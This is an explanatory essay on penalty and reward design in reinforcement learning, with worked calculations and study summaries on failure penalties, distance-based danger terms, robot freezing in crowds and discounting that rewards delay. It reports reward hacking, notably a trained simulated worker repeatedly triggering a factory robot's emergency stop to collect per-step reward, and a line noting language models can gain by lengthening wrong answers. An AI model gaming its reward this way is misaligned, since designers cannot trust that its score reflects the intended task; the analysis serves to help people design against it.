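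The formula from Nangue Tasse and colleagues is best read as giving a penalty large enough for every task whose rewards stay within the given range. Some of those tasks need a smaller penalty or none. For example, an agent with a rewarding goal nearby and nothing to gain from a pool of lava will avoid the lava without any penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are, which is too strong.

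Since D and C are hard to measure, their algorithm estimates the penalty during training as the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted so far. They tested this on a grid with a lava cell, a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a one-in-four chance that a random action would replace the agent's own. They also tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5. With small penalties, agents ended up in the lava, and large penalties slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the environment more random.

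In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals, and any collision ended the episode. Over ten training runs, the robot failed far less often with the estimated penalty than with a standard algorithm or two algorithms designed to respect safety limits. It also collected less reward, partly because it took longer routes. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only failures that end the episode. It also treats all of these failures as equally bad, so breaking a vase is penalized as heavily as hitting a baby.

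Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, instead spread the penalty over the approach to failure. They train a classifier to predict the probability that the agent is on its way to an unsafe state, and subtract λ times this probability from the reward at every step. They assume that the risk rises in a straight line along a run that fails after H steps, and that it passes some threshold η at step T. The best-paid failing run must then earn less than the worst-paid safe run of the same length, which leads to

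λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / (η · γ^T · (1 − γ^(H−T)))

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, risk that starts at zero, and η = 0.9 as in the experiments, the bound requires λ to exceed 14 for H = 50, 32 for H = 200 and 257 for H = 500. These values are far below the one-off failure penalties in the table because the agent is penalized repeatedly and from an earlier point. The bound is still loose, because setting η to 0.5 in the same proof, which does not change the penalty, shows that λ = 27 is enough for H = 500.

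The bigger problem is that the proof assumes a predicted risk of zero for safe runs, while a real classifier will sometimes raise false alarms. At λ = 257, a false prediction of 1% risk subtracts 2.6 from a safe agent's reward at each step, which is more than the best reward it could earn.

Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots that fail when they fall over, with three training runs per robot. It did about as well as a method that learns a model of the robot's movements, slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two. Both did much better than two methods based on adjustable penalties. But Zhang and Guo compared complete methods, and theirs also stops a training run when the predicted risk exceeds 90%. They didn't vary λ around the bound, so the results are weak evidence of whether the formula gives the right penalty size.

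*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It assumes that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within a known number of steps. It uses that number and the range of rewards to calculate how low the estimated value of an unsafe action must be to fall below that of a safe one.

### What happens when researchers vary the penalty

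SafeLife is a grid game with growing patterns of cells, in which an agent can easily wreck patterns unrelated to its task. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports on agents trained with different penalties λ for such side effects. In a pattern-removal task, the exact penalty hardly mattered while it was small. Above roughly 0.35, performance collapsed, and soon afterwards the side effects fell to nearly zero because the agent had stopped doing the task.

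No penalty in the sweep produced both good safety and good performance. As the penalty grew, safety improved only after performance had dropped, and at some intermediate values both were poor. According to the theory, a large enough penalty should produce an agent that is safe and as productive as safety allows. The sweep doesn't test the theorem directly, because side effects in SafeLife don't end the run, but the abrupt change shows that a designer can't count on gradual tuning to find a good value.

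Creating patterns was even harder. Agents could get fairly high rewards or low side effects, but not both, and every agent in the sweep scored below one that did nothing. The experimenters had kept γ at 0.97 so that agents would still gain from making a pattern, even though clumsy agents tend to destroy it soon afterwards.

In a third task, navigation, they varied both λ and γ. The side-effect penalty affected the overall score much more than the discount factor, which had only a weak effect. The agents did not learn to walk through the robust yellow patterns and avoid the fragile green ones at any penalty. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but it remained substantial. The agents seem to have had trouble telling the two kinds of pattern apart, and a larger penalty does not make that easier.

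Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, provides a broader comparison. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained agents on 18 tasks, with three runs per task. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit was an average of 25 steps with unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode. The table shows the results relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the hazards.

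| Algorithm | Treatment of unsafe contacts | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | Ignores them | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty during training | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty during training | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | Recalculates a penalty at every update | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep an agent within its limits throughout training. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that it did this much worse than simpler methods with adjustable penalties. *Safe Value Functions* cites the result as a sign that penalties work well in practice. They do, but the successful penalties rose and fell during training until the agent met its limit. The benchmark did not include a fixed penalty, so it provides no evidence for using a large fixed one.

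Meeting the limit also reduced reward. The two methods that met it earned between a quarter and a third of PPO's reward. On the tasks with a four-legged robot they earned 5% or less, although the same robot learned to move well without penalties for unsafe contacts.

A fixed penalty for failure can be too small or too large. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay enough, the car can profit from driving recklessly. Ray and colleagues add that too severe a fine may stop the agent from learning anything, and that a designer cannot work out the right fine from a safety requirement before training.

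Pham and colleagues had given the same warning a year earlier, that low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration. They offered this as motivation and didn't test a range of penalties. Their maze task used a penalty of 10 for a collision and a reward of 10 for reaching the target, plus small penalties for time and distance. These small penalties could total at most about 4 over a run of 100 steps, so the agent could never gain by crashing early to avoid them. Although the collision penalty was large enough to make crashing a bad choice, an agent trained with these rewards alone scored lower than one that also had a learned filter to block dangerous moves.

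More recent work suggests that the best penalty size varies from task to task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies agents that are penalised for proposing unsafe actions, which a safeguard replaces with safe ones. On a simple pendulum, every penalty size tested gave stable learning and fewer interventions by the safeguard. A simulated quadrotor needed a high penalty to achieve the same result. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the agent and its goal, learning went best with a low penalty.

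### Why a huge penalty fails in training

For an agent that already knows the value of every action, any penalty above the threshold works, so designers might as well pick an enormous one. An agent in training, however, has to learn those values by trial and error, usually with a neural network that can only approximate them.

A large penalty first harms exploration. Suppose a drone gets a reward of 1 for completing a trip, 0 for staying where it is, and −P for crashing. Ignoring discounting, a trip is worth trying only if the chance of a crash is below 1/(1 + P), which is about 9% for P = 10 and about one in 14,700 for P = 14,700. An untrained drone crashes far more often than one in 14,700 trips, so with the larger penalty it may well learn to stay where it is before it learns to fly.

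Some researchers avoid poor exploration at the start of training by using an agent that can already do the task. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with agents that receive a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each violation. For the quadrotor task, these agents began with a policy already trained to follow a path.

Learning software may also undo the penalty. Programs that learn Atari games have often clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes a penalty of 14,700 identical to a penalty of 1. Limits on the size of each update to the network have a similar effect. Other programs divide rewards by their standard deviation. If a penalty of 14,700 arrives once in 10,000 steps and other rewards are around 1, the standard deviation is about 147. An ordinary reward of 1 shrinks to less than 0.01, so the agent can hardly detect the reward for its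 task.

Without such adjustments, the network has to represent values of very different sizes. In the example, safe states have values between 0 and 100, while a state just before a crash has a value of nearly −14,700. A 1% error in the crash value is 147, which is more than the entire range of the safe values. Training typically minimises squared errors, so it mostly reduces errors about the rare disasters and does little to capture small differences between safe routes. Numerical analysts call this kind of problem ill-conditioned, and Massiani and colleagues point out that penalty methods in ordinary optimisation have long had it.

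Large, rare penalties also make results noisy. For a policy that crashes once in a thousand runs, a penalty of 14,700 adds a standard deviation of about 465 to the return. Counting only the noise from crashes, measuring the average return to within 1 point (one standard error) would take around 216,000 runs, compared with about four for a penalty of 65.

*The Weakest Link* (2026) studies what happens when the penalty grows without limit for language models that must keep a cost within a budget while they reason. It proves that the best policy never breaks the budget if its value stays finite in the limit. But if the budget is too tight for any policy to meet, every policy has a value of minus infinity, so none is better than another. The paper therefore suggests setting the budget from the costs of correct answers by a model that has learned from examples. In practice, language models give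 almost every possible continuation some probability, so they can usually make breaking the budget very unlikely but not impossible.

Neural networks also weaken the central argument for large penalties. The proof in *Safe Value Functions* works only if the values of safe states don't depend on what happens in doomed ones. A network generalises between similar states, so a very low value for a doomed state can lower the values of similar safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. They recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, but the designer usually can't calculate it because T_f and the value of the worst safe state are rarely known.

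## What happens when the penalty depends on how near danger is?

Unlike a failure penalty, a danger penalty of −A·e^(−d/σ) starts before the agent fails, so the agent can learn from near misses as well as crashes. σ sets how far from the danger the penalty is still noticeable, and therefore whether it starts early enough for the agent to avoid failing.

### When σ is too small

A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Suppose σ is 0.5 metres, which might suit a slow indoor robot. At the point where the car must begin braking, the penalty is

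A · e^(−10/0.5) = A · e^(−20)

or about two billionths of A. It reaches 5% of A only 1.5 metres from the obstacle, 0.15 seconds before impact. Full braking from there lowers the speed of the crash from 10 metres per second to 9.2.

The car may still learn to brake in time, because learning algorithms pass later penalties back to earlier states. But it would learn the same way from a plain failure penalty, so the danger penalty adds almost nothing at the braking point.

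A larger σ helps at only one speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With σ at 3.3 metres, the penalty at the braking point is 5% of A when the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. At 5 metres per second the car needs only 2.5 metres to stop, and the penalty at that distance is 47% of A. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres, and the penalty is 0.0006% of A. A designer who knows how hard the car can brake can avoid this by dividing d by the current stopping distance instead of by a constant.

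### When σ is too large

A penalty that extends over a long distance also applies in harmless situations. At σ = 3.3 metres, a car driving along a row of parked cars one metre away receives a penalty of 74% of A the whole way down the street. If another street is available, the car may take a long detour to avoid it.

In a crowd the penalties add up. Suppose a robot pays A·e^(−d/σ) per second for each person around it, and the crowd is spread evenly with ρ people per square metre. Adding up the people ring by ring gives a total of about

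2π · ρ · A · σ²

per second, so doubling σ quadruples the penalty. Let A be 0.05, let the goal be worth 1, and let the robot have to cross 10 metres of crowd at 1 metre per second, with one person per square metre. The crossing costs about 0.8 with σ = 0.5 metres and 3.1 with σ = 1 metre. In the first case the robot crosses. In the second it does better to wait well clear of the crowd, forever if necessary.

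Trautman and Krause (2010) named this kind of behaviour the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. The paper is about planning programs that predict where people will walk, not about reinforcement learning. Once the surroundings become complex enough, such a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

Uncertainty may make a robot freeze in a crowd, because the further ahead a planner looks, the wider its predictions spread, until they cover the whole floor. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that robots would freeze even if they knew exactly where everyone was going to walk. Suppose a robot chooses the path with the lowest total of length plus collision penalties. If it treats people's paths as fixed, each extra person only takes up space, so the lowest total can only rise. Trautman concludes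 that it rises without limit as the crowd thickens. That conclusion is too strong if standing still is safe, because the lowest total can then never exceed the total for standing still, although a robot that reaches this limit has frozen.

People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and treats any set of paths as unlikely if two of them come close together. The factor it uses is

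1 − α · exp(−d²/2h²)

with α between 0.9 and 0.99 and h set by how closely pedestrians pass each other. This is another exponential in distance, but here it expresses a prediction that people and robot will avoid each other. Trautman tested the planner in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, as part of a study with 488 runs. At nearly one person per square metre it did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

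Later researchers mostly accepted this explanation. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats that perfect prediction of individuals does not solve the problem, since a robot that expects no cooperation still chooses highly evasive moves. *L2B* (2020) finds that planners trained by deep reinforcement learning can get stuck in the same way, and lets the robot address pedestrians to clear a path. *Frozone* (2020) predicts the zone where a robot is likely to freeze and steers around it. This lowered the freezing rate but could not eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

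*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, reports that learned planners still often stop or become too cautious in crowds. Large penalties can't be the whole explanation. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and a mild penalty within 0.2 metres of a person, and says that robots that run out of time have typically frozen. Ignoring discounting and the mild penalty, setting off under this reward is better than standing still forever if the chance of arriving is above 20%. The frozen robots have probably learned a poor policy, or are waiting for a gap that never opens.

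In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) limit how much the penalties for nearby people add up by scaling the penalty down as more people come near the robot. The penalty is exponential at very close range and linear a little further out, and they apply it through potential-based shaping, not as a plain penalty. They trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in an arena three metres square, then tested it with up to 21. In the densest crowd, it reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs, compared with 80.4% without the scaling and 79.6% with no distance term at all.

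The robot was nearly stationary less than 1% of the time. This doesn't show that the scaling prevented freezing, because the comparison between versions covers only collision-free arrivals. Even for arrivals the evidence is modest, since each figure averages five random seeds and the results without the scaling varied by about seven percentage points from seed to seed.

### Why the agent may rush past the hazard

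Suppose an agent has to pass a hazard right beside its path, at a constant speed v, and pays A·e^(−d/σ) per second. If it passes the hazard at time 0, its distance at time t is v·|t|. The total penalty is

∫ A · e^(−v·|t|/σ) dt = 2Aσ/v

The penalty accumulates every second, so the agent can reduce the total by passing the hazard faster. With A = 1 and σ = 2 metres, the total is 0.8 at 5 metres per second and 0.2 at 20 metres per second, although a crash at 20 would release 16 times as much energy as a crash at 5. Keeping some distance to the side changes the constant, but the total is still inversely proportional to the speed v. With a clearance of one σ, for example, it is about 1.2Aσ/v.

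The danger penalty acts as a per-step penalty that applies only near hazards, so it penalizes delay more heavily in the places where the agent should slow down.

A failure penalty pulls the other way, since fast passes are more likely to end in a crash. Suppose the chance of a crash on each pass is k·v² and a crash costs P. The agent then minimises

2Aσ/v + P·k·v²

and the best speed is the cube root of Aσ/(Pk). The danger weight A is in the numerator, so a designer who raises it to make the agent more careful makes it drive faster. With σ = 2, P = 100 and k = 0.0001, the best speed is 5.8 metres per second at A = 1 and 11.7 at A = 8. The chance of a crash rises from 0.3% to 1.4%.

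This holds only if the agent has to pass the hazard. If it can choose another route or stay at home, a larger A makes it more likely to do so. The same penalty can therefore make an agent avoid hazards whenever it can and hurry past them when it can't.

### Multiplying the penalty by speed

The simplest fix is to multiply the penalty by a power of the speed v. Each factor of v in the rate adds a factor of v to the total penalty.

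| Penalty per second | Total for one pass | Total at 20 m/s relative to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| A·e^(−d/σ) | 2Aσ/v | one quarter |
| A·v·e^(−d/σ) | 2Aσ | the same |
| A·v²·e^(−d/σ) | 2Aσ·v | 4 times |
| A·v³·e^(−d/σ) | 2Aσ·v² | 16 times |

Multiplying the penalty by the speed v makes it accrue per metre instead of per second. The agent no longer gains by rushing, but the penalty gives it no reason to slow down either. The penalty on time to collision that Rehberg and Alexis use has the same property on a head-on approach at constant speed. The time remaining falls by one second every second at any speed, so the total penalty up to contact is always the same.

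With a factor of v², slowing down does reduce the total danger penalty. Crawling past would minimise it, so the designer also needs a penalty for time. If that penalty is c per second and the road is L metres long, the total is 2Aσ·v + c·L/v, which is smallest when the speed is the square root of cL/(2Aσ). For L = 20, c = 0.5, σ = 2 and A = 0.05, that is 7.1 metres per second. Doubling A lowers it to 5, as a designer would expect from a danger weight. The total danger penalty grows with speed as fast as the energy of a crash only if the factor is v³.

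Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a speed-squared penalty to train an agent for a realistic car-racing game. The agent earned reward for progress along the track. Its discount factor was about 0.98 at ten decisions a second, so a reward five seconds ahead kept about 37% of its weight. Fuchs and colleagues observed that such discounting weakens the incentive to brake before a bend. They therefore subtracted

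c · v²

at every step on which the car touched a wall. This is a penalty for contact, so a car a centimetre from the wall pays nothing.

Without the penalty, the agent did not brake for sharp bends and ground along the walls instead. With a fixed penalty for contact, the agent either ignored the penalty or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of touching a wall, depending on the penalty's size. One possible reason, based on the rushing calculation, is that a fixed penalty per step adds up to less on a given stretch of wall if the car scrapes along it faster, whereas a penalty of c·v² adds up to more. Fuchs and colleagues report these failures in two sentences, without measurements, so it isn't clear how many penalty sizes they tried.

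With the speed-squared penalty, the agent beat the fastest human lap in all three combinations of car and track, two of which had more than 50,000 human entrants. It began slowing about 100 metres before a hairpin bend. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) kept the same penalty for a later agent, to stop it from saving time by hitting walls.

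A penalty for merely being near a wall would probably have slowed the agent, because the fastest line through a bend uses the full width of the track. The game's own computer driver keeps a margin from the walls, and leaves some bends up to 50 kilometres per hour slower than the agent. The agent kept no such margin, and when Fuchs and colleagues delayed its reactions by 100 milliseconds, it braked too late for the sharpest bend, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds. That is acceptable in a game, but on a real road a designer would want the margin, and some penalty for nearness is one way to get it.

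### When the agent has to estimate the danger

Distance to a wall is easy to measure, but a robot with only a camera has to guess how likely it is to hit something. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, train a set of neural networks to predict the probability of a collision over the next second or two. Their robot chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest cost, which includes the term

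λ · v² · p

where p is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of that probability. To get p, they take the networks' average score, add a multiple of the spread between their scores, and convert the result into a probability. For illustration, an average score of −3 alone gives 5%. If the spread is 2 and the multiple is 1, the score becomes −1 and p becomes 27%. For the same collision cost, the robot must then fly at less than half the speed. So it goes slowly where the networks disagree, has its first collisions at low speed, and speeds up as it learns.

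In simulation, a quadrotor that ignored the uncertainty reached its target speed but had high-speed crashes during training. One that allowed for uncertainty crashed at lower speeds. On a real quadrotor, allowing for uncertainty made crashes substantially rarer, but the quadrotor learned more slowly and never quite reached the target speed. A model car that allowed for uncertainty had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as well, but that comparison used only two training runs for each version.

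Raising λ alone did not reduce collisions, which is the most useful result for a designer. A plausible explanation is that when the network wrongly predicts almost no chance of a collision, the penalty is tiny whatever λ is. Kahn and colleagues also tried replacing the measured uncertainty with a constant. Small constants did not improve safety, and a very large one made the quadrotor safer but much worse at its task. The extra caution helped only when it was concentrated in unfamiliar situations. They also warn that an estimator that is too pessimistic produces a robot that is "perpetually scared".

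### A driving reward based on time headway

Time headway is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed of the one behind, which gives the number of seconds it would take to close the gap if the vehicle in front stopped instantly. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe the risk in their driving reward as a negative exponential of time headway. They apply it to the vehicle in front and the one behind, each with a weight of 0.5. The reward is −20 for a collision and 1.5 per step for driving at the speed limit.

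Read literally, the description gives a penalty of 0.5·e^(−h) for the vehicle in front, where h is the headway in seconds. This is 0.30 at half a second, 0.18 at one second and 0.07 at two. The penalty for a given gap sensibly increases with speed, because 20 metres is a headway of two seconds at 10 metres per second but only two thirds of a second at 30. Between two vehicles travelling at the same speed, the front and rear terms balance when the car is halfway between them.

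The weights, however, make the risk penalty small relative to the speed reward. The penalty for the vehicle in front can never exceed 0.5, which is what the car earns by driving at a third of the speed limit. Suppose the limit is 30 metres per second and the car is 20 metres behind another. Speeding up from 20 to 30 metres per second adds 0.5 to the speed reward at that step and only 0.07 to the risk penalty. The agent therefore has to learn to keep its distance mainly from the collision penalty, so the problem of late failure returns.

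Anyone who reuses a formula like this should check the sign of the exponent. With −0.5·e^(+h), the penalty would rise from 0.8 at a headway of half a second to 3.7 at two seconds, so the car would learn to tailgate.

### The total danger or the worst moment

All of these penalties accumulate over a run, so many small dangers can add up to as much as one large one. Suppose σ = 0.5 metres and the robot receives one step's penalty for each person it passes. A robot that passes twelve people at 1.5 metres receives a total of 0.60·A, while one that passes a single person at 0.3 metres receives 0.55·A, so the near miss counts as the better route. If the designer applies only the highest penalty of the run, the near miss receives eleven times the penalty of the other route.

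The best evidence on this choice comes from a study in which the learner tried to cause danger. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in the controller of a mobile factory robot by training a simulated worker to walk in ways that would make the robot hit it. While the robot was moving, the worker earned a reward of e^(−d) at each step, where d was the distance between them. A collision that revealed a flaw earned between 100 and 200 and ended the run.

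When the rewards were summed, the worker often stopped looking for collisions. It stepped in front of the robot, which made an emergency stop. The worker then stepped away so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. At 1.25 metres, the edge of the robot's smaller safety zone, each step earns 0.29, so about 350 steps earn as much as the least valuable collision. Huck and colleagues tried ending runs in which the worker lingered in the zone without a collision, but this only reduced the problem.

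Huck and colleagues then rewarded the worker once, at the end of each run, for the single most dangerous moment. They found no further reward hacking, and average computing time fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the test. The worker also found more collisions than random walking did in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 of 27 with the summed reward. They stress that this is one case study of one robot.

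Part of the lesson should carry over when the agent is penalised for danger instead of rewarded for it. A penalty equal to the highest value of A·e^(−d/σ) during a run depends on how close the agent came, not on how long it stayed, so the agent gains nothing by rushing. But after one bad moment, anything less dangerous adds no penalty for the rest of the run, so a drone that has clipped one branch has no reason to stay clear of the others. The penalty also depends on the past, so the agent needs to know its worst value so far. To avoid a long wait for the penalty, a designer can apply the increase each time the agent sets a new worst value. Without discounting, these increases add up to the peak.

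### An exponential in the total cost

An agent that minimises its average penalty may accept a small chance of a large one. Suppose one route has a 10% chance of a penalty of 10 and otherwise no penalty, while another always has a penalty of 2. The average penalties are 1 and 2, so the agent takes the risky route.

Exponential utility makes large totals count for more before the averaging. Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied it to sequential decisions in 1972. If C is the total cost of a run and β > 0 is the risk parameter, the agent minimises

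(1/β) · ln E[e^(β·C)]

where E is the average over all possible runs. The logarithm converts the result back into units of cost, so a certain cost of 2 still counts as 2. With β = 0.5, the risky route counts as

2 · ln(0.9 + 0.1·e^5) ≈ 5.5

and the agent takes the safe one. The preference changes at a β of about 0.15. For small β, the formula is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, it approaches the worst possible cost, which here is 10.

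The budget penalty φ(C − B) applies its exponential after averaging, so it is the same for a steady cost of 1 as for a 10% chance of a cost of 10. Exponential utility differs between the two. It is also convenient to compute, because the agent doesn't have to keep track of the costs it has already incurred. Since e^(β(a+b)) equals e^(βa)·e^(βb), those costs multiply every remaining option by the same factor and don't change how the options rank. For the same reason, the agent becomes no more careful when it has almost used up its budget.

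With discounting, however, a cost t steps ahead enters the exponent as β·γ^t·c, so the agent is less averse to risks that are further off. Its aversion to a particular hazard therefore grows as the hazard approaches, and the best policy can depend on the time as well as the state.

Learning from samples is harder still, because the result depends heavily on events the agent may never have seen. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a cost of 50 averages 0.05, but with β = 0.5 it counts as 36. In a thousand trial runs, there is a 37% chance that the disaster never happens, in which case the agent's estimate is zero. If it does happen, a single run contributes e^25, or 72 billion, and outweighs all the others combined. At β = 0.5, a total cost of about 180 is already too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, unless the program works with logarithms throughout.

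The average can be infinite. Suppose each step in danger costs 1 and is followed by another such step with probability 0.9. The expected total cost is only 10, but the exponential average is infinite for any β above about 0.105. If every available policy carries a risk like this, the agent can't rank them. The limit on β also depends on the units. An engineer who switches from counting minutes of danger to seconds multiplies every cost by 60, and has to divide β by 60 to keep the same behaviour.

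## Why do some penalties teach an agent to wait, or to end the episode early?

When a penalty shrinks with time, an agent can reduce it by doing nothing. Suppose a robot has to cross a hazard once. The designer charges it 10·e^(−t/50) for crossing at step t, and 0.05 for every step it waits beforehand. The total is

0.05·t + 10·e^(−t/50)

At the start, waiting one more step adds a penalty of 0.05 but reduces the penalty for crossing by about 0.2, so the robot waits. That reduction shrinks as the curve flattens, and it falls to 0.05 when e^(−t/50) is a quarter, at t = 50·ln 4, or about 69 steps. The robot then crosses. Its penalties total about 6.0 (3.5 for waiting and 2.5 for crossing), compared with 10 for crossing at once. The hazard has not changed, so if the crossing had a 10% chance of wrecking the robot at step 0, it still has a 10% chance at step 69.

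Raising the danger penalty only makes the robot wait longer. If the danger penalty starts at A, decays with a time constant of τ and competes with a step penalty of c, the robot crosses once the danger penalty has fallen to c·τ, which is 2.5 here whatever A is. Doubling A from 10 to 20 adds 35 steps to the wait. The robot crosses immediately if the step penalty is at least A/τ, which is 0.2 in the example with A = 10. If the run stops after 119 steps or fewer and crossing earns no reward, the robot does best by never crossing.

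A penalty that decays with time makes sense when the danger also fades, as it does on a road that empties after rush hour. Otherwise, waiting lowers the robot's penalty without making its action any safer.

### Postponing a fixed penalty

Ordinary discounting also rewards delay, and the delay can last longer. Suppose crossing carries a fixed penalty of 10, each step carries the same 0.05 penalty, and γ = 0.98, a time constant of about 50 steps. Crossing now gives a total penalty of 10, while crossing one step later gives 0.05 + 0.98 · 10 = 9.85. Because discounting counts from the present, the agent faces the same comparison at every step, so it never crosses. Waiting forever gives a total discounted penalty of only 0.05/(1 − 0.98) = 2.5.

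In general, an agent puts off a penalty P forever if P is larger than c/(1 − γ). A language model can gain in the same way by lengthening a wrong answer. A reward for arriving weakens the incentive to wait, because waiting also postpones the reward. In this example, the agent crosses if the reward is above 7.5.

Delay is most attractive when the reward comes at a fixed time and the agent can change only when the penalties come. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. They rewarded it only for its position in the last second, so that it would have no reason to rush. It was also penalized throughout the run for motor torque, collisions and abrupt movements, and these penalties were larger when it walked. The robot learned to wait until the last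 moment and then run. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor, which their learning algorithm needed for stability.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the penalty at each step is the square of the robot's speed, and the robot has 300 steps to cover a fixed distance. Without discounting, a constant speed is best. At γ = 0.99, the best speed grows by about 1% per step, so the robot starts at 16% of its average speed and finishes at more than three times the average. If walking at any speed also carries a fixed penalty, the robot probably stands still at first instead of moving slowly.

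Rudin and colleagues added a small penalty for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. They also had to make the reward period long enough to force a stable stop, because otherwise the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out. A real robot would then have crashed, but in training the episode ended before the crash could be penalised.

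### When standing still is the best policy

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated pedestrians to walk as people do, which they took to mean using as little energy as possible. In their basic model, a person moving at speed v uses

e_s + e_w·v²

watts per kilogram, with typical values of 2.23 for e_s and 1.26 for e_w. Energy per metre is lowest at v* = √(e_s/e_w), about 1.33 metres per second, which is close to the speed at which people actually walk. The natural reward is minus the energy used, and it fails badly.

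An untrained pedestrian agent wanders without finding its goal and receives penalties for both the time it takes and the energy it uses walking. It doesn't yet know how to reach the goal sooner, but it can reduce the energy penalty by walking less, so it gradually learns to stop.

Even a pedestrian that knows the way may do best to stay put. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared constant speeds and found that at a typical γ of around 0.99 the best speed can be zero. If the pedestrian can vary its speed, and there is no time limit and no reward for arriving, the best speed at a distance x from the goal is

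v* − x/τ

with τ in seconds. Their simulation ran at ten steps per second, so γ = 0.99 gives a τ of about 10 seconds. Ten metres from the goal, the pedestrian should walk at 0.33 metres per second. More than about 13 metres away, it should never set off.

Even without discounting, a time limit can make standing still better than walking. Walking at v* uses exactly twice as much power as standing still, so a walk is worthwhile only if the time limit is more than twice as long as the walk. With the experiments' 20-second limit, walking to a goal more than 13 metres away is again not worthwhile.

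The trained agents behaved as the calculations predict. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used five crowd scenarios, with eight training runs each. Agents trained directly on energy, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions, ended up standing still. Their average scores, which combine energy used with a penalty for not finishing (lower is better), were between 450 and 463. Agents that first learned to walk under a different reward, and switched to energy plus a reward for progress, scored between 58 and 111.

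A further test in one scenario separates the two explanations. Agents that could already walk to their goals were then trained on the pure energy reward. At γ = 0.99 they went back to standing still, but at γ = 1 they kept walking about as efficiently as before. Since these agents had already learned to reach their goals, discounting is the likely reason they stopped.

To fix this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues recommend a reward of 2√(e_s·e_w), about 3.4, for each metre of progress. A pedestrian heading straight to its goal then receives −(√e_s − √e_w·v)² per second. This is zero at v* and negative at any other speed, so the pedestrian gains nothing by delaying.

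Waiting was the right choice in one of the five scenarios, where a moving obstacle temporarily blocked the way. Agents trained first with a penalty for speeding learned to dash in front of it. Agents trained on energy and progress from the start waited for it to pass or went behind it, and averaged 85, compared with 111 for the first group. Penalizing all waiting would discourage it even in cases like this one.

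### Ending the run to escape its costs

A per-step penalty accumulates until the episode ends, so the agent can also reduce its total penalty by ending the episode sooner, whether by reaching the goal or by crashing.

Let the step cost be 1 and let h be the hazard rate. The agent pays 1 now. At the next step the run ends with probability h, at a cost of D, and otherwise the agent is back where it was. Its expected discounted cost C therefore satisfies

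C = 1 + γ·(h·D + (1 − h)·C)

which gives

C = (1 + γ·h·D) / (1 − γ·(1 − h))

With γ = 0.99 and no hazard, an agent that lives forever receives a total discounted penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a hazard of 10% per step and D = 0, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2. The danger reduces the penalty by about 91 points because it acts as extra discounting.

| Hazard per step | Death costs 0 | Death costs 50 | Death costs 100 | Death costs 200 |
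|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 55 | 100 | 191 |
| 100% | 1 | 50.5 | 100 | 199 |

More danger makes the agent better off if the penalty for dying is less than 100, and worse off if it is more. For a per-step penalty of c, this threshold is c/(1 − γ), the total discounted penalty for living on forever. It doesn't depend on the hazard rate, because the hazard rate changes how likely the agent is to die at each step but doesn't change which of the two penalties is larger.

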